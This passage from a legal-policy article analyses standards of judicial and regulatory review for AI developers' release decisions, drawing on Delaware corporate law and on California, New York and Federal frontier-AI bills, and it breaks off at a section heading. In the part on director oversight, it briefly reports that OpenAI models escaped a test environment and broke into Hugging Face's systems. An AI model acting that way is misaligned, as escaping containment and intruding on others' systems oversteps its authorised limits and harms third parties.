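# Judicial and Regulatory Review of AI Developers' Decisions to Deploy, Restrict or Reassign AI Systems

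## Which decisions are reviewed, by whom and how strictly

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide when to release a model, who may use it, and which work to give to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In judicial and regulatory review, a court or public agency examines such a decision and can overturn it or penalise the company. How strict this review should be remains unsettled. Under the most restrained position, limited review, courts and regulators would step in only if a company acted in bad faith or broke a statute. Under other positions, companies would have to take the care that a sensible firm would take, or an agency could stop a release that it considers too dangerous.

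The argument mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

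### Deploying, restricting and reassigning

Deploying a model means putting it to use, for example by adding it to a chat app or letting an agent handle refund requests for an online shop. Definitions differ on whether a developer's internal use counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The bill treats internal use separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment, so internal use can qualify.

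A developer restricts a model when it withholds a release, limits a feature or cuts off a user. For example, it might close the account of a customer who keeps asking the model for help with breaking into other firms' networks. Developers can also restrict a model in advance by choosing their customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "trust-based access", which confines a capability to people unlikely to misuse it, among its possible safeguards. The person with a grievance after a restriction is the customer who has lost the service, whereas after a release it is often a stranger whom someone has used the model to harm.

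Reassignment means moving an agent to other tasks, permissions or users, or retiring it from its present work. An agent that used to sort a firm's invoices might get authority to pay them. The model is the same and no new outsider has access to it, but a mistake now costs money. Rules written for releases cover only some of these changes. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", a significant change in how it deploys a model that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are new features, new ways to customise the model, and publication of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI also tests significant agents that it deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Giving the invoice agent authority to pay would probably trigger neither rule.

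### How a developer reaches a release decision

Large developers make these decisions under a safety framework, a published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release or use a model. A framework covers all of a company's most advanced systems. Buhl and colleagues distinguish it from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough in one setting. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The evaluation group METR compared all twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

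The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still described its own as voluntary in the April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a developer that departs from its own rules may also break the law.

At OpenAI, the review of a release starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model's capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, which protections address it, how well they work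 and what risk remains. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the panel's members and may decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision.

Anthropic's process ends similarly. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on the deployment plans that follow. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. Both must approve the report only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers'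 models pose unavoidable risks anyway. Neither company gives the staff who run the tests a veto.

An outside reviewer has to establish which rules applied when the decision was made. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, four of them from that year. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which it presented as an account of how it meets legal requirements. Both documents are in force, but they set different thresholds. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much like the statutes. It also commits the company to write down why it found a model's risks acceptable and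 what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, which may be the most useful record for a reviewer.

### Three relationships that share a vocabulary

Calls for "deference" on AI risk are ambiguous unless it is clear who is judging whom. A court may judge a company directly, as when an injured person sues for damages or a public prosecutor seeks a penalty. A regulator may judge the company, or a court may judge the regulator, usually because the company has challenged the regulator's actions. In that last case, deference favours the regulator, so a deferential court can leave a developer under very strict control.

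The FRONTIER Act provides for three kinds of review. The Attorney General could sue a developer that fails in its transparency and reporting duties, and the court would decide whether the developer had broken the law. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had been careful and honest. If the developer then challenged a final order in court, the judge could set the order aside only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, which US courts already apply to agencies, the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its decision rationally, not whether the judge would have suspended the model.

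The meaning of "reasonable" depends on who is reviewing what. When a court reviews a company, the word usually describes the company's conduct. The bill forbids developers to make knowingly inaccurate statements in their public reports on a model, except for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so honesty alone would not qualify a developer for the exception. For a regulator, reasonable safety is more often a level of protection that the product must reach. Under the bill's version of this standard, licensed auditors would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. When a court calls an agency's decision reasonable, it means that the agency's reasoning is coherent. An agency's suspension of a model could be reasonable in this sense even if the company had also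 acted reasonably in releasing it.

### From no review to a fresh decision

The standard of review determines how wrong a decision must be, and in what way, before a reviewer may set it aside or penalise it. The main standards can be ranked roughly from most to least deferential.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | What the challenger must prove |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing | No proof would help, because the reviewer has no power over the decision |
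| Bad faith | Was the decision honest and for a proper purpose? | Dishonesty, an improper purpose, or conscious disregard of a known duty |
| Gross negligence | Did the decision-maker give the matter serious attention? | Carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake |
| Rationality | Do the reasons fit the facts? | That the decision-maker ignored an important fact or gave reasons that do not support the result |
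| Reasonable care | Would a sensible firm have done the same? | That a sensible firm would have taken a further precaution, and that its absence caused harm |
| Proportionality | Was the measure suitable, necessary and not excessive? | That a milder measure would have worked as well, or that the burden outweighs the aim (often the decision-maker must show the opposite) |
| Fresh decision | What is the right answer? | Only that another decision would be better |

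These tests come from different areas of law. Courts use bad faith and gross negligence in suits against company directors, reasonable care in accident cases, and rationality and proportionality in challenges to public authorities. Applying either of the last two to a private company means borrowing a test from public law. The order of the list is only approximate.

Suppose a developer has built an agent that can operate a computer unaided. The safety team objects to the release in writing because its tests did not cover attacks on small organisations, and it asks for a delay to test for these. The chief executive reads the memo, replies that the company's monitoring will catch such attacks, and releases the agent on schedule. Criminals then use it to steal a clinic's patient records, and the clinic sues.

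If the decision is not reviewable, the clinic's claim fails at the outset. The clinic probably also loses under a bad-faith test, because an executive who hears an objection and disagrees with it has not been dishonest, and under a framework like OpenAI's the decision belonged to the chief executive. Corporate law gives directors similar protection through the business judgment rule, which presumes that they acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. The clinic would have a stronger case if the executive had hidden the memo from the board or had known that a statute required the missing tests.

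A gross negligence standard also takes into account how carefully the decision-maker considered the matter. The chief executive read the memo and answered it, which will usually be enough to meet the standard. If the memo had gone unopened, the clinic would have a real chance of winning.

Whether the decision was rational depends on how the company replied to the safety team. Monitoring is a relevant answer to the team's worry if the company had some evidence that its monitoring works. If the company had mentioned only a rival's launch date, it would have left the objection unanswered, and the reviewer could set the decision aside for that reason. The reviewer still does not judge whether the monitoring was good enough.

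A court applying the reasonable care standard does consider that question, and the result is likely to change. The memo is strong evidence against the company because it proves that the company foresaw the danger and knew of a modest precaution, a delay for testing. The judge weighs the burden of that precaution against the likely harm, a comparison that some courts have written as a formula. The company might still win with evidence that competent developers would have trusted the monitoring, and the clinic must also show that the missing tests would have prevented the theft.

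A reviewer applying a proportionality test would ask whether the company could have achieved the same commercial aim less dangerously, such as by releasing the agent only to vetted customers at first. If so, the company could lose even though many competent firms would have launched in full. A reviewer who takes a fresh decision reads the test results and decides whether the agent should be on the market. The executive's honesty and diligence are then irrelevant. Strict review removes the company's advantage of having decided first, but the reviewer may still approve the release on the same evidence.

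### Burden of proof, documents, timing and remedy

The name of a standard does not settle who bears the burden of proof, and the party that bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with new models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. A reviewer who needs proof of danger could do little with that statement alone, while one who needs proof of safety would hold the model back. Safety cases follow the second approach. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

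The FRONTIER Act shifts the burden between stages. If a developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. In court, a final order stands unless the judge finds it arbitrary or unlawful. People who sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe would face the heaviest burden, because they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not".

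The clinic also needs to obtain the memo. In US civil cases, plaintiffs generally get a defendant's internal documents only after the claim has survived an early motion to dismiss. This is a particular problem for claims of bad faith, because the evidence of what an executive knew is in the company's files. OpenAI records its advisory group's decisions and reasoning and lets employees request a summary, but it may redact what it tells the public. Anthropic commits to showing unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. These arrangements make a whistleblower more likely, which helps outsiders somewhat, but they do not give outsiders a right to see the record. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to unredacted material, and would give a developer at a hearing all the information the Secretary relied on.

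A judge who hears the case before release has to predict the harm, while one who hears it after the theft knows what happened and will find the danger more obvious than the chief executive did. By then some decisions can't be reversed, because people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep them. Delay can also hurt a company under a suspension order. Under the FRONTIER Act, filing a lawsuit would not pause the order, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore miss a launch even if it was right about its model.

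Remedies also vary in strength. For breaches of its transparency and reporting duties, the bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. One day's penalty is small for a company in the bill's top size class, which has revenues above $5 billion over three years, but a year's breach could cost $365 million. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can matter more than these penalties. Courts normally want proof of irreparable harm before they grant one, but the bill would drop that requirement where someone has violated an emergency order or is about to. A successful rationality challenge often achieves much less, because the decision goes back to whoever made it. For the clinic, that could mean that the safety team's memo gets a longer reply while the same agent stays on sale.

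## The case for reviewing only bad faith and breach of statute

Under limited review, the clinic in the earlier example gets nothing for its stolen records, because the chief executive was honest and broke no statute. Defenders of limited review have to explain why a court should accept that outcome, and their explanation starts with how little a judge can know about a model.

### Why a court might leave the decision alone

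The developer has run the tests, seen its safeguards work and fail, and knows which results its own engineers distrust. A judge sees only a selection of that evidence, years later, through experts paid by each side. The judge is at the greatest disadvantage in deciding how much testing is enough, the question that decides the clinic's case. No test programme covers every use of a general-purpose model, so after an accident a plaintiff can nearly always name one more test that would have caught the problem. In a 1989 takeover case, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest US corporate disputes, described courts as "institutionally poorly equipped" to decide a similar question, how much information a board should gather before it acts (quoted in Helleringer and Möslein, *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, 2025).

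Courts also see only the releases that went wrong, because nobody sues over a model that was released on thin evidence and caused no trouble. This skewed sample adds to the effect of hindsight.

Fear of such suits may keep useful models off the market. Suppose a model finds security flaws in software. It might help a thief break into one clinic's systems and help a hundred other clinics secure theirs. The first clinic can sue the developer, but nobody pays the developer for the thefts the model prevents. If the developer delays release by six months, the clinics left unprotected have no claim against it. A court applying a reasonable care standard is supposed to count the benefits of release, but a lawyer advising a nervous company will think first about who is likely to sue.

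Liability can also change what staff write down. A company that expects a safety team's memo to count against it in court has a reason to ask staff to raise doubts by phone instead. Under a bad-faith standard, the same memo and the chief executive's reply mostly help the company, because they show an honest disagreement. But this standard can also discourage executives from learning about problems. Bad faith depends on what people knew, so an executive who never asks for the safety test results is harder to catch than one who reads them and goes ahead. Limited review therefore needs some duty to become informed, as in corporate law, in addition to a ban on dishonesty.

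Another objection, which would hold even if judges were perfectly informed, is that how much risk the public should bear is a political choice. A legislature can hear from hospitals, software firms and security researchers, set a rule in advance for every developer, and answer to voters if it chooses badly. A court decides after the event, for two parties, and a court in the next state may decide the opposite. Limited review allows as much regulation as voters want, since courts can enforce each new statutory duty, but it relies on legislatures to write those duties in time.

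### The business judgment rule, step by step

Corporate law has long treated directors in roughly this way, under the business judgment rule. The rule is most developed in Delaware, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.

The typical case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors in the company's name because the people in control will not. Any damages go to the company. The shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the claim first, or allege specific facts showing that the board could not consider the request impartially. If the shareholder can do neither, the court dismisses the suit at the start.

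The standard wording of the presumption in the directors' favour comes from *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court decision whose facts suggest how strong the presumption is. A parking company had given Leo Fink, who was 75 and owned 47% of its shares, a five-year contract at $150,000 a year and $225,000 in interest-free loans. The plaintiff alleged that Fink had picked every director. The court found these allegations too general to cast doubt on the board's judgment, but let the plaintiff redraft them.

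A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving a conflict of interest. A director has a conflict if, for example, he votes to release a model early because a firm he owns gets paid at launch. Simply wanting the company to make money does not count, because the shareholders want that too.

Gross negligence by directors in informing themselves also rebuts the business judgment presumption. The leading case is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*. Van Gorkom chaired Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. He proposed a price of $55 a share to a buyer after calculating only that the buyer could finance a purchase at that price. He then called a board meeting for the next day without telling most directors what it was about, spoke for twenty minutes, and got their approval within two hours. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the bottom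 of the fair range, and nobody asked why. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

The court found the directors grossly negligent in how they had informed themselves, even though they were experienced and the $55 price was well above the market price of about $38. It was not judging whether $55 was a good price. The directors argued that events over the next four months had confirmed their decision, but the court considered only the information reasonably available to them on the day. That limit is the rule's main protection against hindsight, and in this case it excluded evidence the directors had relied on in their defense.

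The equivalent at an AI developer would be a board that approved a release after a short talk from the chief executive, without a test report. A board that had read the report and asked about its gaps before approving the release would be protected even if the report later proved wrong. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what their officers tell them, but only if the report addresses the matter they are deciding and they do not rely on it blindly.

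Bad faith is the remaining ground for review. In the *Disney* litigation, shareholders challenged a $130 million severance package for Michael Ovitz, who had been the company's president for about fifteen months. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2006 that the directors had made "protected business judgments", as Morris James' *Disney Ruling Affirmed* (2006) reports. The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case* (2006) sets out the two kinds of bad faith that the court recognised, an actual intent to do harm and "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", neither of which includes gross negligence alone.

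Directors who lose the presumption can still win the case, but they must prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. That test suits a merger or a pay package, where a court can examine the price. It would fit a model release badly, because a release has no price to examine and the people it harms may not be shareholders.

*Van Gorkom* also provides some historical evidence that directors fear liability. Directors' insurance rates rose sharply after the ruling, according to Open Casebook, and Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt charter clauses that remove damages for breaches of the duty of care. Such clauses are now standard, though they do not cover bad faith or intentional misconduct, as Potter Anderson (2006) notes. A director who was grossly negligent but honest will therefore normally pay nothing, and for damages claims against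 directors without a conflict of interest, the rule has come close to a pure test of good faith. However, directors in 1985 feared for their personal savings. A company that pays damages out of its revenue has less to fear, so the episode is weaker evidence about how developers would behave.

### Directors who fail to watch

The business judgment rule covers decisions, but much of what could go wrong at an AI developer would be a failure to decide anything, as when nobody on the board asks whether the monitoring works. Delaware handles inaction under a separate doctrine named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery decision, which held that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows a lack of good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), under which directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they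 set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases they must have known they were not doing their duty. Because the court classed this failure as disloyalty, the charter clauses do not excuse it.

Plaintiffs bear a heavy burden when they seek to hold directors liable for failed oversight. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) highlights the court's remark that good-faith oversight will not always prevent employees from committing crimes. According to Open Casebook, Delaware courts dismissed every claim of this kind for many years.

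That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its plants killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, including condensation that dripped into empty ice cream cartons. According to the complaint, managers received the warnings but did not pass them on. The board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about safety.

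Blue Bell's directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's answer that nominal compliance "does not imply" any monitoring by the board. Managers briefed the board on operations but chose for themselves whether to mention safety. An analysis on JD Supra explains that leaving this to managers' discretion is not enough where compliance is "mission critical".

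In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes allegations that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash of October 2018, and that it ignored warnings between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. The judge let most of the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The case then settled for $237.5 million, as another JD Supra article reports. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings both came before trial, when a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so neither established what the directors had known.

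Severe risk from AI models is probably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's charitable duties, reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether any warning reached the board's safety committee. If none did, a shareholder suing the directors would have to show that the company had no system for passing such warnings to the board. Directors who did receive a warning, discussed the danger and honestly underestimated it would probably escape liability.

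### Why knowing illegality is never protected

If a developer expects to earn $10 million a day from an early launch that would break a reporting rule with a penalty of $1 million a day, its directors may sincerely believe that paying the penalty serves the shareholders. Delaware law still treats the decision to launch as bad faith. In *Disney*, the court listed intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith, and the statute on charter clauses does not let a company excuse its directors from damages for a "knowing violation of law".

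Courts should review breaches of statute because Delaware authorises companies to carry on lawful business, and directors' discretion extends only to lawful ways of doing it. Deference also assumes that no higher authority has already weighed the competing interests. Where a legislature has decided that developers must report, directors have no judgment to make on that question, so a court has nothing to defer to. If directors could treat fines as the price of breaking the law, the statute would bind only companies whose profits were smaller than the fine.

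The principle covers violations that directors know about. Directors who misread an unclear statute in good faith remain personally protected, though the company may still owe the penalty. Limited review of AI developers would separate personal from company liability in the same way, since breach of statute is a separate ground that may not require dishonesty.

### What Delaware changed in 2025 and 2026

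Delaware has recently made its law more protective of directors. Senate Bill 21, which took effect in March 2025, creates safe harbours for deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. If an informed committee of disinterested directors approves such a deal, or in some cases if the disinterested shareholders do, the people involved are protected from damages and court orders (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February 2026. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, links the ruling to the state's concern that companies will reincorporate elsewhere.

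Senate Bill 21's safe harbours leave the tests for bad faith and oversight unchanged, but its limits on demands for company records may matter more to an AI developer's shareholders. Shareholders usually prepare an oversight suit by demanding such records, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety work in a form they can produce. The act limits what Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) calls "vexatious books and records demands", mainly by confining them to formal papers such as minutes and materials that went to the board. A safety memo that went only to the chief executive would usually not be covered. A plaintiff can still use minutes that never mention safety, but they are better evidence of a gap in oversight than of what an executive knew.

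### Public benefit corporations and OpenAI's safety committee

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. But under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit.

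Courts also review the balance very lightly. Directors satisfy their duty if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. At a private company worth $500 billion, that means a stake of $10 billion. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so listing would let many more investors sue, though still not the clinic.

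OpenAI is subject to stricter terms because it began as a nonprofit and needed two state attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, directors of the operating company may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the operating company's board.

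The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds ways to enforce these terms. OpenAI must contractually give the committee an effective right of approval and notify the attorney general in advance of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

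The terms mainly set who decides and for what purpose. They don't make a court decide whether a release was safe enough, so they stay close to limited review. But they may make bad faith easier to prove. A director of an ordinary company who favours an early launch because it will bring in revenue has a proper motive, but an OpenAI director who lets revenue settle a safety question is acting for a purpose that the charter forbids, and an email saying so could be enough to prove bad faith.

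People disagree about how well the arrangement works. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter has since testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee twice formally requested a model delay and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony but found no sign in September 2026 that the committee had its own staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the operating company's board. OpenAI had not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders could not tell which decisions the committee must approve.

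### Shareholders and strangers

All of this law concerns what directors owe to "the corporation and its shareholders", as Open Casebook's *The Basics* puts it. The Boeing settlement compensated the company for its own losses, and the passengers' families had to sue Boeing under other law. The business judgment rule has never been a defence against injured outsiders, so a company cannot defend itself in such a suit by proving that its board was informed and honest. Applying the rule to the clinic's claim would be a new step and would need its own justification.

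Shareholders chose to invest, can sell, and elect the board. They gain when a risky launch succeeds, and if they hold shares in many companies they can absorb the loss when one fails, so they may sensibly want directors who take chances. The clinic did not agree to the risk and, unless it is a customer, gets none of the profit. Even Delaware courts stop deferring when a decision-maker stands to gain at the expense of the people he is supposed to protect. A developer deciding how much risk to impose on strangers is nearly always in that position.

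A good reply concedes that the clinic is nothing like a shareholder but argues that the original reasons for restraint still apply. A judge knows no more about the model when the plaintiff is an outsider than when the plaintiff is a shareholder, and still sees the accident in hindsight. Outsiders also have interests on both sides of the dispute, and they include the hundred clinics that the model helped to protect. They rely on the legislature to protect them from self-interested companies, and courts conducting limited review still enforce whatever the legislature enacts.

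This reply is strong where lawmakers have considered a danger and chosen a rule, but much weaker where they have not yet considered it, because then they have not decided that the clinic should bear the loss. Accident law generally reflects this distinction. Compliance with a statute counts in a defendant's favour, but courts usually treat the statute as a minimum and ask what else a careful firm would have done.

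Limited review might be easier to defend if it followed Delaware's new treatment of conflicts. Courts could defer to a decision to release a system only when people with no financial stake in the release had seen the safety evidence and had the power to stop it. OpenAI's committee formally resembles this arrangement, although the overlap between the two boards would weaken the case for deference. A developer that left the decision to its chief executive would get no deference.

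### Directors who rely on AI

The argument from expertise depends on decision-makers understanding what they are deciding. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, doubt that this will stay true in boardrooms. They argue that courts defer to directors because directors' decisions, even bad ones, are their own. If a board follows the output of an opaque system that it can't question, there may be no judgment for a court to respect. The EU's AI Act does not regulate boards, but it makes this problem easier to see by requiring human oversight, traceable records and advance risk assessment for certain AI systems. A court can check whether a board took those steps without second-guessing its strategy.

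Montagnani and Passador do not want to weaken the business judgment rule. They would keep deference where AI tools inform human judgment and withhold it where the tools replace that judgment. They also warn that companies could complete the Act's paperwork without thinking about what it contains. They write about companies that use AI in decisions on hiring, credit and strategy, so their argument applies to a developer's release decisions only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect. A developer may not fully understand its model, but it understands the model better than a judge does, and the argument from expertise requires nothing more.

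Helleringer and Möslein start from a board's duty to be informed. As AI tools become cheaper and more accurate, they expect courts to ask why a board did not use them, and a decision made without AI might lose the rule's protection. They limit this argument to problems with relevant past data. Without such data, a statistical prediction can give false confidence, and experienced intuition may be the better guide. Relevant data is often missing when a developer releases a model with new capabilities.

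They also cite experiments in which people tended to adopt AI advice in full, especially on numerical questions. This matters for developers that use their own models to run and summarise safety tests. Under Montagnani and Passador's reasoning, executives who approve a release based on such a summary would receive no deference if nobody had checked it. A test confined to bad faith would still protect them, provided they honestly believed the summary.

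## What a test of bad faith or breach of statute would catch

How much limited review protects a developer depends mainly on which duties legislatures have enacted. If a statute requires a company to follow its own published framework, a court would ask whether the company ran the tests it had promised. But to decide whether a company had breached a statute that forbids releasing any model that creates an unreasonable risk, the court would have to judge whether the release was too dangerous, which is the question defenders of limited review want to keep away from judges.

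US states have considered both kinds of law since 2024. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier safety law, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states settled on the kind that makes developers keep their promises, though New York first passed a much stricter bill.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

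The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they "approach" ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, and the review of this evidence before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.

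The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If it promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, it breaks the law by skipping even one test, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it promises outside testing only where it considers such testing useful, skipping a test is probably lawful. The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it did not include a duty of care in the operative sections.

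The other duties mostly concern paperwork. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These duties suit limited review because a judge can decide most disputes about them without understanding the model.

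Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. The penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

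SB 53 would do little for the clinic in the earlier example. Suppose the company's framework promised to test agents for cyberattacks that could cause $1 billion in damage, the act's threshold. The safety team wanted tests for attacks on small organisations, so skipping them probably broke no promise. Even if it did, the Attorney General would collect the penalty and the clinic would get nothing. The clinic would have a better chance with an ordinary accident claim, because SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. California has therefore enacted the breach-of-statute half of limited review while keeping the stricter review that already existed.

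### The ban on unreasonable risk that New York withdrew

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). SB 1047 would have forbidden developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass harm.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, in the first version of its RAISE Act. It barred large developers from releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability" and notes that SB 53 has no equivalent. The label is partly right, because the ban did not mention what the developer knew or how carefully it had worked. A company that tested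 diligently and honestly judged the risk acceptable could still have broken the law. But a court would first have had to find the risk unreasonable, which requires the kind of weighing that judges do in negligence cases.

Suppose criminals had used the company's agent against many hospitals at once and more than 100 patients had died. Under the first RAISE Act, the Attorney General would have called experts to testify about what the missing tests would have revealed, how much good the agent did elsewhere, and whether a release to vetted customers would have been safer. A court that could review only for bad faith and breach of statute would have heard all this evidence, because the statute made it relevant. The chief executive's honest belief in the monitoring would not have been a defence. The penalties were much larger than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30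 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature had already agreed to amend it. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Her objection is serious because a company can check whether it has filed a report but cannot be sure that a risk is reasonable until a court has ruled.

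The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version and drops the ban. It follows California's model but is stricter in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten matters, and the developer must report incidents within 72 hours. The amendments also removed some protection for developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the earlier text would have required that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it.

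New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the act. If courts treat a breach of those rules as a breach of the statute, the department could widen limited review without new legislation. For example, it could specify how much detail a framework needs. But it would struggle to justify a rule that restored the ban on unreasonable risk, since the legislature has just removed that ban.

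### Illinois adds an auditor

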